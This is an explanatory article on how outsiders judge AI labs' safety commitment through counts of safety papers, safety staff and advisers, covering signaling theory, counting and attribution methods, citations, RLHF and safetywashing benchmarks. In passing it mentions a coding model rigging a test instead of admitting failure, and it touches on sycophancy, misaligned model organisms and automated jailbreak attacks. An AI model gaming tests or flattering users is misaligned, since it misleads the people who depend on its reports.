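# Alignment publication counts and safety staffing as measures of AI lab commitment

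## What paper counts and staff counts are meant to show

Publication counts and staffing figures are rough measures of how much effort an AI company puts into safety. Journalists, policy researchers and job seekers compare companies by how many safety papers they have published, how many of their employees work on safety, and which well-known safety researchers advise them. They mostly compare frontier labs, which are companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time.

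People who count papers and safety staff usually want to know how committed a lab is, meaning how willing it is to give up speed, money or computing power for safety when they conflict. Plenty of safety work requires no sacrifice on balance, because customers also prefer a chatbot that doesn't insult them or delete their files. A lab with no commitment at all would still do that work. The informative cases are those where a lab chooses to ship later, earn less or run fewer experiments for the sake of safety. Labs make those choices in private meetings, and outsiders often can't even tell that there was a choice. A model released in June looks the same whether the lab always planned on June or delayed it from April.

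Labs disclose little that would let anyone reconstruct such decisions. They rarely publish how they split their computing power between safety and everything else, or which launches their safety staff objected to. Papers, job titles and the names of advisers, on the other hand, are public. So outsiders use them as indicators, an indicator being something observable that people use to estimate something they cannot observe directly. (A bank does the same when it looks at a borrower's payment history to guess whether the next loan will come back.)

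### Safety, alignment and capabilities research

Capabilities research makes AI systems more able or more useful, for example by finding a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power. Safety research aims to prevent harm from AI. One example is developing a filter that catches requests for help with a biological weapon. Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, for example by training a coding model to admit that its program failed a test instead of rigging the test.

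These limits differ between counts. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a think tank survey of papers from three labs, covers work on systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. A paper on racial bias in a hiring tool probably falls outside that definition, although it is about preventing harm from AI. Safety research also overlaps with commercial work. For example, training a model to follow instructions more closely is alignment research by the definition above, and it makes the model easier to sell.

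### The labs

Five companies come up again and again in arguments over these counts.

- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its founders left OpenAI in 2020 over concerns that the company was putting commercial products ahead of safety, as Lazzaro recounts in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (2024).
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and began as a nonprofit.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI lab and makes the Gemini models.
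- xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the Grok chatbot. It merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in early 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI that July, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). In October Musk announced yet another name, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), and the company now goes by SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, as in SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026).
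- Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a startup that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy.

SSI is an exception. By August 2026 it had published no research in two years, and for most of that time its website held little more than a mission statement and a link for job applicants, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet. SSI had still raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), and Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported that Nvidia had taken a substantial stake in the lab while it still had no product. Because SSI had not released a model, it's doubtful whether it was a frontier lab at that point.

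SSI is a useful test of these counts. It scores zero on papers, and its share of safety staff is either close to 100% or close to zero, depending on whether the person counting accepts the company's description of safety and capability as a single technical project.

### Inputs, outputs, authority and outcomes

Evidence about a lab's safety work comes in four kinds, and much of the confusion about counts comes from mistaking one kind for another.

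Inputs are the staff, computing power and money a lab puts in. Outputs are what the work produces, such as papers, test suites and software tools. Authority is the ability to stop things, and its strong version, stop authority, is the formal power to delay or block the training or release of a model. Outcomes are how the lab's models behave in use or in testing.

A staff count measures one of several inputs. Thirty researchers who cannot get time on the lab's chips may achieve less than ten who can, and outsiders can see headcount far more easily than access to chips. A paper count measures an output, but it doesn't show whether anyone applied the methods to the models the lab sells. A lab might publish excellent work on small research models and leave its main product unchanged. Its models may also behave well because of work it never wrote up.

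Advisers are harder to classify. A famous safety researcher on a company's list of advisers is a small input, some hours of advice, unless the researcher has the authority to stop work or at least a right to see what is going on. The listing looks like evidence of authority because people assume that the researcher would object to something reckless and that the company would have to listen.

Of the four, authority comes closest to the definition of commitment, because it concerns the moments when safety conflicts with speed or money. But it is hard to see from outside, and formal power that nobody ever uses is ambiguous evidence. Outcomes are easier to observe, since anyone with access to a model can test it, but good behavior depends on competence as well as commitment, and a weak model may be harmless because it is weak. This is partly why broader assessments, such as the Future of Life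 Institute's AI Safety Index, mix several kinds of evidence.

### Costly signals

If papers and hires are only indirect evidence of commitment, an outsider has to decide how much weight to give them. Economists' standard way to think about this goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which considers employers who can't see how able an applicant is. Any applicant can claim to be able, so the claim carries no information. But a degree can, even if its courses teach nothing useful for the job, as long as it is harder for less able people to get.

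*Signaling*, a set of lecture slides on the model, gives a numerical example. An employer would pay $350,000 to a high-ability worker and $250,000 to a low-ability one. If the employer can't tell them apart and a fraction q of applicants have low ability, everyone gets the average, $350,000 − $100,000 × q. With q at one half that is $300,000, so high-ability workers each get $50,000 less than they would if the employer could identify them. If employers instead pay the high salary only to people with a degree, the degree raises pay by $100,000. Only high-ability workers will then get one if it costs them less than $100,000 in money and effort and costs low-ability workers more. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. If the cost is low enough that both groups get the degree, the employer learns nothing from it, which is a pooling equilibrium.

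The same reasoning applies to labs. Suppose a reputation for commitment is worth $10 million a year to any lab, committed or not. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Action | Cost to a committed lab | Cost to an uncommitted lab | Net gain, committed | Net gain, uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a steady stream of safety papers | 3 | 5 | +7 | +5 |
| Give outside testers the power to delay releases | 6 | 25 | +4 | −15 |

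The papers cost the committed lab less, since it would have done most of the research anyway. But publishing still leaves the uncommitted lab $5 million ahead, so it publishes too, and the papers don't distinguish the labs. The power to delay releases can distinguish them, because a committed lab would have held back many of the same releases anyway and so loses little, while an uncommitted lab loses the launches it would have rushed. An action separates the labs only if the committed lab loses less by it than the reputation is worth and the uncommitted lab loses more.

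Whether an action distinguishes a committed lab from an uncommitted one depends as much on the value of the reputation as on the cost of the action. If being known as a safe lab became worth $30 million a year, the uncommitted lab would accept even the outside testers, and accepting them would no longer be evidence of commitment.

Signals are rarely conclusive. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is committed, and that 90% of committed labs publish safety papers regularly, compared with 60% of uncommitted ones. Seeing papers should raise the outsider's estimate to 60%, and seeing none should lower it to 20%. On these numbers, papers are weak evidence of commitment, while their absence is fairly strong evidence against it. But this asymmetry depends on committed labs almost always publishing, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. IAPS points out that a lab may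 keep safety work private to avoid showing adversaries what they would have to get around. If only 60% of committed labs published, the same share as uncommitted labs, a lack of papers would not be evidence either way.

Spence also distinguished signals, which applicants can choose to acquire, from indices, which they can't change. Anthropic's origin is an index. Rivals can't copy it, but it also stays the same whatever Anthropic does later, so it can't be used to detect a change in the company's priorities.

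### What a paper, a hire and an adviser cost

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals in AI into four types by how the sender bears the cost. With "tying hands", the sender makes a public promise and bears a cost if it breaks the promise. The sender incurs sunk costs at the start and installment costs later. It also incurs reducible costs at the start, but can earn them back over time.

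A safety paper is mostly a sunk cost. If four researchers who each earn $1 million a year spend three months on one, the lab spends $1 million on their pay, plus computing time, and rivals can learn from the result. But the lab can recover some of what it spends. CSET gives investment in more interpretable models (ones whose inner workings people can follow) as an example of a reducible cost, and any safety method that also improves the product partly pays for itself. To that extent an uncommitted lab would fund the work too, and the paper is weaker evidence of commitment than its cost suggests.

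Hiring safety staff is closer to an installment cost, because the lab keeps paying every year. But the lab can later cut these staff or move them to other work, and an old headcount won't reflect that. Hiring also carries a risk that is probably greater for uncommitted labs. People who take safety jobs tend to care about safety, and if a lab hired them for show, they can quit and criticize it publicly. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the risks of future powerful AI, said on resigning in May 2024 that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This risk makes a hire a better signal than a paper of the same price, unless the lab can keep former employees quiet. Lazzaro notes that OpenAI had made employees sign intense non-disparagement agreements, which would have reduced the risk.

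An unpaid adviser costs a lab almost nothing, but the lab risks embarrassment if the adviser leaves and explains why. Appointing one is therefore a mild form of tying hands. The commitment is weaker when the adviser gets to see less, because someone who never learns about a reckless decision has no reason to resign over it.

A good reputation for safety could bring a lab large benefits. In 2024 experienced AI researchers and engineers were reportedly getting pay packages as high as $10 million, according to Lazzaro. If its reputation lets a lab hire one person at that level for 10% less, it saves $1 million, as much as the hypothetical paper cost. Lazzaro argued that demonstrated commitment to safety might become an important factor in the competition for talent and that Anthropic had been the main beneficiary so far. The evidence was thin. It consisted mainly of Leike's move from OpenAI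 to a nearly identical job at Anthropic and included no hiring data. Leike also probably knew enough people at both companies not to need a count of papers. Counts presumably matter more to outsiders, such as a graduate student choosing between offers, a legislator's aide or a reporter. IAPS lists reputation, regulation and usefulness to the product among labs' incentives to do safety research.

A lab can raise its paper and staff counts without cynicism, because researchers like to publish and companies like to hire people with good reputations. But once these counts bring in recruits and goodwill, Goodhart's law applies. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them as instruments of control. The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, because people who gain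 from a high score work on raising the score. A lab could divide one study into three papers, add a safety researcher's name to a product paper, or rename fifty "trust engineers" as "AI safety engineers". Each of these would raise a count without changing when the lab releases its models or how they behave.

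## How safety papers are counted

Anyone who counts safety papers has to choose where to look for them, decide which ones are about safety, assign each to a lab, and then report a total, a share or a number of citations. There is no standard way to do any of this, and different choices put different labs in first place. The method also affects how much a lab gains from tricks such as splitting one study into three papers. Splitting adds two papers to the lab's total but probably few citations, and it adds two to a count of major conference papers only if reviewers accept all three.

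IAPS found 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities and found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) sorted 378 posts and papers from three labs' websites. The largest of the four counts, from 2026, found 2,328 safety papers among the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three big machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

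| Count | Period | Where it looked | How it assigned papers to labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | January 2022 to July 2024 | Three labs' websites and a preprint server | First author's employer, or presence on the lab's website |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020 to March 2025 | A research database, plus Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites | In proportion to authors |
| Finke | 2016 to 2025 (DeepMind from 2023) | Three labs' websites | Whichever lab posted the item |
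| Conference count | 2019 to 2026 | Three conferences | Lead organization, and separately any author |

### Choosing where to look

AI researchers publish at conferences, on preprint servers such as arXiv (which don't require peer review), and in posts on company websites. Labs differ in which of these they use, so a source that covers one lab well can miss another entirely. OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, had nothing from Anthropic when Strauss and colleagues used it. Anthropic would have scored zero if they had relied on OpenAlex alone, but with its papers included, it came first in their ranking by citations to safety research.

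They filled the gap by collecting research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, partly by reusing what IAPS had gathered. But this meant that they counted different labs' research by different rules. Every research item on those two websites counted as generative AI research, including blog posts that didn't just repeat a paper. A paper from Google or Microsoft counted only if it was in OpenAlex and had a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in its title or abstract. They didn't go through Meta's website by hand, and they warn that their paper probably understates the companies' research impact as a result. They count 64 generative AI papers for Meta and 62 for Anthropic, but I wouldn't conclude from those numbers that Meta published more.

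IAPS staff went through the three labs' websites by hand and used code to find arXiv papers that had certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the labs. The arXiv search misses safety papers whose titles lack those terms. None of the 80 papers was about multi-agent safety, the study of what can go wrong when several AI systems interact, such as pricing programs that collude against customers. But DeepMind had a team called "Game Theory and Multi-Agent" and had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation in groups of AI agents. The title "Melting Pot 2.0" contains none of the search terms. Other relevant papers were missed because the first author worked elsewhere or because DeepMind's website didn't link to them. IAPS acknowledges that its count of zero understates the labs' work in this area.

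The data had gaps outside multi-agent work too. A reader checked it against mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), the field they knew best, and found that about half of DeepMind's papers were missing. Most of those papers also had neither the right words in the title nor a link on the company's website. "Circuits Updates", a set of short research notes from Anthropic, was counted because it was listed as a paper on Anthropic's website. DeepMind may have a stricter definition of a paper.

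The search also had a bug. IAPS first reported 61 papers, because faulty code had left out relevant ones from arXiv, and the corrected total is 31% higher. The first version listed three research areas in which the labs had published nothing, and the corrected version lists two. So at least one of the original zeros came from the software and said nothing about the labs' priorities. (The corrected report still gives the number of interpretability papers as 19 in one place and 17 in another.)

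Collecting everything on a lab's website avoids the problem of search terms, but it misses work on any other websites the person counting doesn't know about. Anthropic puts much of its alignment research on a separate blog, which Finke's program didn't cover, so it missed at least 15 posts. One was "Subliminal Learning", which describes how a model can pass traits to another model through data that seem unrelated to them. Another reported on an exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models.

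The omission matters a lot for the count's most striking result, a falling share of safety research at Anthropic, because most of the missing posts date from 2025. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic's main research page had 30 items that year and 12 of them, or 40%, were about safety. Adding 15 missing safety posts would raise the share to 27 out of 45, or 60%. An omission of this size could produce much of the decline by itself.

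The conference count has the most even coverage because every paper in it went through peer review at one of the same three conferences. But it leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety research, so it undercounts the work of labs that publish mostly on their own websites. The count is better suited to tracking how much of mainstream machine learning is about safety than to comparing companies.

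Some people have tried to avoid these problems by following citations or choosing papers by hand. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 known safety papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's model to read the 3,000 or so that it confidently judged to be about safety. This method can find papers with uninformative titles, but it favors topics close to the original 350 and still underrepresents blog posts. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a curated survey, lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and 6 from Meta. Its editors say they mostly capture work that is easy to write a paper about. The counts also depend on how many items the editors thought worth listing, so they reflect the editors' selection more than the labs' output.

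### Deciding what is safety research

A paper on racial bias in a hiring tool probably falls outside the IAPS definition. Strauss and colleagues would include it, since "ethics and bias" is one of their eight categories of safety and reliability research. The conference count would exclude it because ethics and fairness have their own category there, as do truthfulness and reliability. IAPS also distinguishes between papers on the same topic. It counts research on making a model forget how to design bioweapons but not on making it forget a particular person's data, because the latter has less to do with large-scale risks.

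A broad definition of safety research favors labs that work on many kinds of harm over labs that concentrate on catastrophic risks, and a narrow definition does the opposite. Under either definition, someone still has to judge whether a given paper is capabilities research labeled as safety.

Studies also differ in how they apply these definitions. People at IAPS categorized papers by reading titles and abstracts, and sometimes whole papers, then used a language model to check their work. This is manageable for 80 papers, but with thousands, software does most of the categorizing.

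Strauss and colleagues first kept every paper whose title or abstract contained at least one word from a list that included "safety" and "alignment" but also "evaluation", "testing" and "control". About half of the 9,439 papers passed this filter, which could admit almost any paper that measures how well a model performs. The researchers then used an OpenAI model to check whether each remaining paper was about safety, and it rejected most of them. The final count of 1,178 therefore depends heavily on that model's judgment, but the paper calls the model o3-mini, o4-mini or 4o-mini in different places, so someone trying to repeat the count wouldn't know which to use.

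For the conference count, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, classified each paper by its title and abstract. Its instructions and its reasoning for each safety paper are public, so readers can look up individual decisions.

Finke had a Gemini model estimate, from the title alone, the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The topic can be hard to guess from a title. "Putting up Bumpers", for example, is a post on Anthropic's alignment blog about catching and correcting misaligned models. Finke then rounded each probability, so an item with a 60% chance of being about safety counted fully and one with a 40% chance didn't count at all. Out of ten items at 40% each, one would expect about four to be about safety, but rounding gives zero. Adding up the unrounded probabilities would have avoided this, provided they were reasonably accurate.

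The total also doesn't show which kinds of safety research a lab does. The conference count includes 657 papers on interpretability, 457 on training methods for alignment, 298 on robustness to adversarial inputs, and 286 on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. These four areas make up 73% of the total. Only nine papers are on control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, and only five are on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them. A lab that specialized in control could do a great deal of safety work and still have few papers in the count.

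IAPS found a different mix, in which 31 of 80 papers were about better ways to use human feedback in training. Strauss and colleagues looked separately for papers on areas where deployed AI could do harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These made up only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. A lab could therefore publish the most safety papers and still have almost none on how its products affect its users.

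### Assigning papers to labs

Many safety papers have authors from more than one organization, and three methods of assigning credit are common. Any-author counting gives a lab full credit for a paper if any author works there. Lead attribution gives credit only to the organization that led the paper. Fractional counting divides credit among the organizations in proportion to how many authors each has.

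A paper might have four authors. The first, who ran the project, works at a university, two work at Google DeepMind, and one works at Anthropic.

| Rule | University | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-author counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Lead attribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fractional counting | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

A paper that DeepMind wrote with two other organizations can count as a whole paper, half a paper or nothing for DeepMind, depending on the counting method. If the paper has 120 citations, fractional counting gives DeepMind 60 of them. Any-author counting credits each of the three organizations with a whole paper, so adding these totals across labs counts the same paper three times and overstates the size of the field.

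Under the hybrid rule IAPS used, a paper whose first author is at a university doesn't count for any lab unless DeepMind or Anthropic has put it on the company's own website. A lab can therefore raise its total by linking to papers that others led.

In the conference count, Google DeepMind has 107 safety papers by any-author counting and 42 by lead attribution, so other organizations led about 60% of the safety papers its researchers worked on. DeepMind is ahead of OpenAI (74) and Anthropic (51) by any-author counting, but third by lead attribution, behind MATS (48), a fellowship program in which experienced researchers mentor newcomers, and Mila (46), an AI research institute in Montreal.

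These rankings are rough. The software used a looser standard for naming universities and nonprofits as leaders than for naming companies, so it credited Mila with leading some papers that its members had only coauthored or mentored. It also missed an estimated 10% of affiliations. The counts of 42, 46 and 48 papers are so close that small errors could change the order.

The best rule depends on the question. Lead attribution probably best reflects what a lab chose to work on. But it gives no credit for mentoring, and a DeepMind researcher who supervises a MATS fellow for months may well do more for safety than one who leads a minor paper. Any-author counting gives that researcher's lab full credit, but gives the same credit to a lab whose employee commented on a draft. Fractional counting is a compromise that assumes all authors did equal work, which is rarely true. It also favors labs that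 keep projects in-house. A paper by ten DeepMind employees counts as one paper for the lab, while a paper by one employee and nine academics counts as a tenth.

Strauss and colleagues report their data with and without fractional counting. Fractional counting reduces the companies' total of safety and reliability papers from 383 to 255, a drop of a third, and the universities' from 795 to 438, a drop of 45%. The universities presumably lose more because their researchers write more often with people outside the eleven institutions in the study. An author with two affiliations counts toward one of the eleven if possible, so someone who splits their time between Microsoft and a European university counts entirely as a Microsoft author.

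Any-author counting is also the easiest rule to exploit, because adding a name to a paper takes almost no effort. The incentive to add names may be growing. For its 2027 conference, ICLR allows each author at most one paper that has no author qualified to review. The organizers acknowledge that this tempts qualified researchers to offer "gift authorships" on work they didn't contribute to. Many researchers at frontier labs are qualified, and a gift authorship from one of them on a four-author paper would give the lab a whole paper under any-author counting, a quarter of one under fractional counting and none under lead attribution.

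Paper counts also depend on which research groups are treated as part of a lab. DeepMind merged with Google Brain, another Google AI group, in April 2023. IAPS counts only DeepMind before the merger and the combined lab after it. Strauss and colleagues combine Google and DeepMind for the whole period, which is partly why their fractional count of generative AI papers is so much higher for Google DeepMind (969) than for OpenAI (64) or Anthropic (62).

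### Totals and shares

A lab's number of safety papers is its total number of papers multiplied by its safety share, the fraction that are about safety. This gives large labs an advantage in totals. On the figures above, Google DeepMind published almost 16 times as many generative AI papers as Anthropic. Even if all 62 of Anthropic's papers had been about safety, DeepMind would have matched it with a safety share of 6.4%. As expected, Google DeepMind has more safety papers in the fractional totals of Strauss and colleagues than any other company or university they tracked.

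Shares remove the effect of size, but they tend to favor small labs. A small lab can specialize, while a large one is likely to publish on weather forecasting, biology and robotics as well, and those papers lower its safety share without reducing its safety work. DeepMind does an especially large amount of scientific research. Labs also don't publish most of the research that improves their best language models, so the denominator omits work that competes with safety for staff and computing power. A lab that published only its safety papers would have a safety share of 100%, however few people it had working on safety.

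A lab can also raise the share of its papers that are on safety by publishing less about everything else. Suppose it publishes 1,000 papers a year, 100 of them on safety. If it cuts the others from 900 to 400, the safety share doubles from 10% to 20%, although the lab does no more safety research than before. Strauss and colleagues found that published generative AI research did decline between 2023 and 2024, particularly steeply at Google DeepMind, and they mention commercial secrecy as a possible reason.

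Shares are also noisy for labs that publish little. Finke's data include 86 items from Anthropic over five years, or about 17 a year. If the true share is 50%, chance alone gives a 90% confidence interval of roughly 20 percentage points either side in a typical year. For DeepMind, with 233 items over three years, the same calculation gives about 9 points. Finke smoothed the estimates across years, which reduces the noise, but the labs' intervals still overlapped or nearly did.

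Besides the decline at Anthropic, Finke found a slight improvement at DeepMind and a clearer one at OpenAI. Finke concluded that people who judged only by current output might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally. Finke acknowledged that the count treats a post on OpenAI's or Anthropic's website the same as an entry in DeepMind's index of papers, although OpenAI seems to be pickier about what it posts. Finke also suggested that Anthropic's product teams might have begun to post more, which would lower the safety share without any cut in safety research. That possibility and the missing alignment blog make the decline at Anthropic weak evidence of a change in priorities.

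A lab's numbers are easier to interpret next to those of the whole field, which has grown fast. In the conference count, the share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
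| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 25-fold rise in the share is less precise than it sounds, because the model classified only nine papers from 2019 as safety research. Five more would have made the rise about 16-fold. The model also applied a 2026 idea of safety to older papers that used different terms. But the growth since 2023 involves hundreds of papers a year, so such mistakes can't explain most of it.

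The number of safety papers at conferences grew more than sevenfold between 2023 and 2025, so a lab that doubled its own count would have had a smaller share of the total. Most of the growth came from people with no visible link to the established safety organizations and their funders. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 in 2026 whose full text was available. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together have at most 232 of the 2,328 papers, or about 10%, even when counting every paper with at least one author from these labs. A rising number of safety papers at a lab may therefore only mean that the subject has become popular among the people it hires.

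### Citations

Counting citations is meant to reflect that some papers matter much more than others. A paper that hundreds of researchers build on gets more weight than one nobody reads. It also makes splitting a study into three papers less attractive, unless each one collects the citations the single paper would have had.

The companies compare much better with universities on citations than on paper counts. In data from Strauss and colleagues, the five companies have fewer than half as many generative AI papers as the six universities (1,527 compared with 3,578) but about 50% more citations. OpenAI's papers average 278 citations, Anthropic's 131 and Google DeepMind's 72, while no university averages more than 30.

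The ranking of the labs also depends on the measure. By number of safety papers, Strauss and colleagues rank Google DeepMind first among the companies, followed by Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. By citations to safety papers, Anthropic is first, OpenAI second and DeepMind third. Someone could use the same dataset to argue that any one of several labs leads in safety research.

Citations are so unevenly distributed that a single paper can determine the ranking. OpenAI's "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" had about 13,000 citations, but the data included only an earlier version with no citations attached. Including the paper would have raised OpenAI's citations for all generative AI research from 17,709 to about 30,700. The paper alone had more citations than all of Anthropic's research, which had 8,127. If the classifier had labeled it as safety research,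 which seems likely because it is about alignment, OpenAI would have ranked first in safety citations by a wide margin.

It isn't clear that the paper should have been counted. Researchers cite it largely because its method makes language models useful, so its citations reflect its influence on the whole field and not just on safety. Older papers have also had more time to collect citations, so a lab that did important safety work in 2022 and then stopped would still have looked strong in March 2025, when the data end. Citations are therefore a particularly poor guide to whether a lab's priorities have changed recently.

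### AI-assisted papers

All of these counts become harder to interpret as AI reduces the work needed to produce a paper. The clearest figures come from outside safety research. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. Its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. It limited each author to five papers and required a video explanation of each one. The public list of 2027 submissions nevertheless has 1,665 papers, about twice the 2026 total. The committee blames tools that let people write papers on important problems without understanding them.

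The conferences that matter for counts of safety papers are growing as well. According to STOC, ICLR received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have accepted between 20% and 30% of submissions in recent years. If ICLR accepted a quarter of those 60,000, it would publish 15,000 papers, more than all three conferences combined accepted in 2025. If 8.3% of those papers were about safety, ICLR 2027 alone would add about 1,250 safety papers, compared with 999 from ICLR and ICML together in 2026. The organizers may well accept a smaller fraction. AI tools also aren't the only reason for the growth, since the field was expanding quickly before they existed.

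A workshop on mechanistic interpretability, a topic closer to safety, received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The share with a single author rose from about 9% to 24%. The organizers ran the submissions through software that detects AI-generated text and found much more of it in 2026 than before. NeurIPS used the same software on the 2026 submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. It decided to reject 178 of them (18.4%) without review for breaking its rules on AI-generated text, and to ask for evidence that people had played a substantial part in writing another 123.

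Peer review filters out some AI-generated papers. At the interpretability workshop, papers that read as heavily AI-generated were accepted much less often, and over 90% of spotlight papers had little or no text that the software flagged. Counts based on conferences are therefore less vulnerable to such papers than counts based on preprints or company blogs, where a lab can post as much as it likes.

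But plenty of AI-assisted research is good, and good papers also cost less than they used to. The $1 million safety paper in the earlier example took four researchers three months. If AI agents let them finish in one month, the same salaries pay for three papers. A lab could then triple its output of safety papers without spending more money or staff time on safety, so each paper would be weaker evidence of commitment. The safety share of a lab's papers is a more reliable measure than the total, provided that AI speeds up safety research and other research about equally.

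The attribution rules don't correct for any of this because they are based on author lists, which don't include AI agents. If one lab employee and a hundred agents write a paper in a week, all three rules count it as one paper for the lab, the same as a paper that took the employee a year.

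## Capabilities research counted as safety research

Some research makes a model both safer and easier to sell, so anyone who counts safety papers has to decide whether to include it. IAPS concedes in a footnote that there is no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as safety research and became a standard step in building chatbots.

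### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

After its first stage of training, a language model can only continue text. If someone types in a question, the model may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common online. RLHF turns it into an assistant in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the lab trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each request, and people say which they prefer. The lab uses these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people would like a given answer.
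3. The first model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the lab adjusts the first model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

The safety motive for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was that nobody can write down everything people want from an AI system, but people can often recognize good behavior. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post by someone who worked on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, describes it as groundwork for harder techniques, in which AI systems would help people judge work they can't evaluate alone. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers the author talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical.

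RLHF turned out to be very practical. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, performed as well as a model with over 100 times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), according to *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*. The data of Strauss and colleagues omitted the InstructGPT paper's 13,000 citations. ChatGPT followed in late 2022 and reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

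RLHF's contribution to that success is less clear. One commenter on the post credited RLHF with most of the success and estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities. The post's author thought that training on good sample dialogues would have worked about as well, and that easy access to a chatbot mattered more. But the author accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total AI investment by 2% to 5%.

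The alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a model aligned. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the tax is negative for RLHF, since labs adopted it widely for making models better at their tasks as well as less toxic. But RLHF made InstructGPT worse on some question-answering and translation tests, and OpenAI could fix most but not all of the decline.

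### Safety benchmarks that track capabilities

If a safety score goes up whenever a lab trains a bigger model, the lab can present capabilities progress as safety progress, which is known as safetywashing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigates which benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) make this possible. Dan Hendrycks, who has advised xAI, co-wrote it.

They first needed a measure of general capability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, which covered subjects such as math, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark so that the models had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 results that varies most from model to model. A model's capabilities score is that sum:

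score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The squares of the weights add to 1, so if all 12 weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B, a strong open model at the time, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. This score accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

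Ren and colleagues then compared the capabilities scores with results on safety benchmarks, which were scored so that higher meant safer. They used Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. It is 100% if both measures put the models in the same order and −100% if the orders are opposite. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the SAT and ACT math tests, and they found an average of 67.5% between pairs of their own capabilities benchmarks. They called anything below 40% low.

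| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
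| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behavior in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% |

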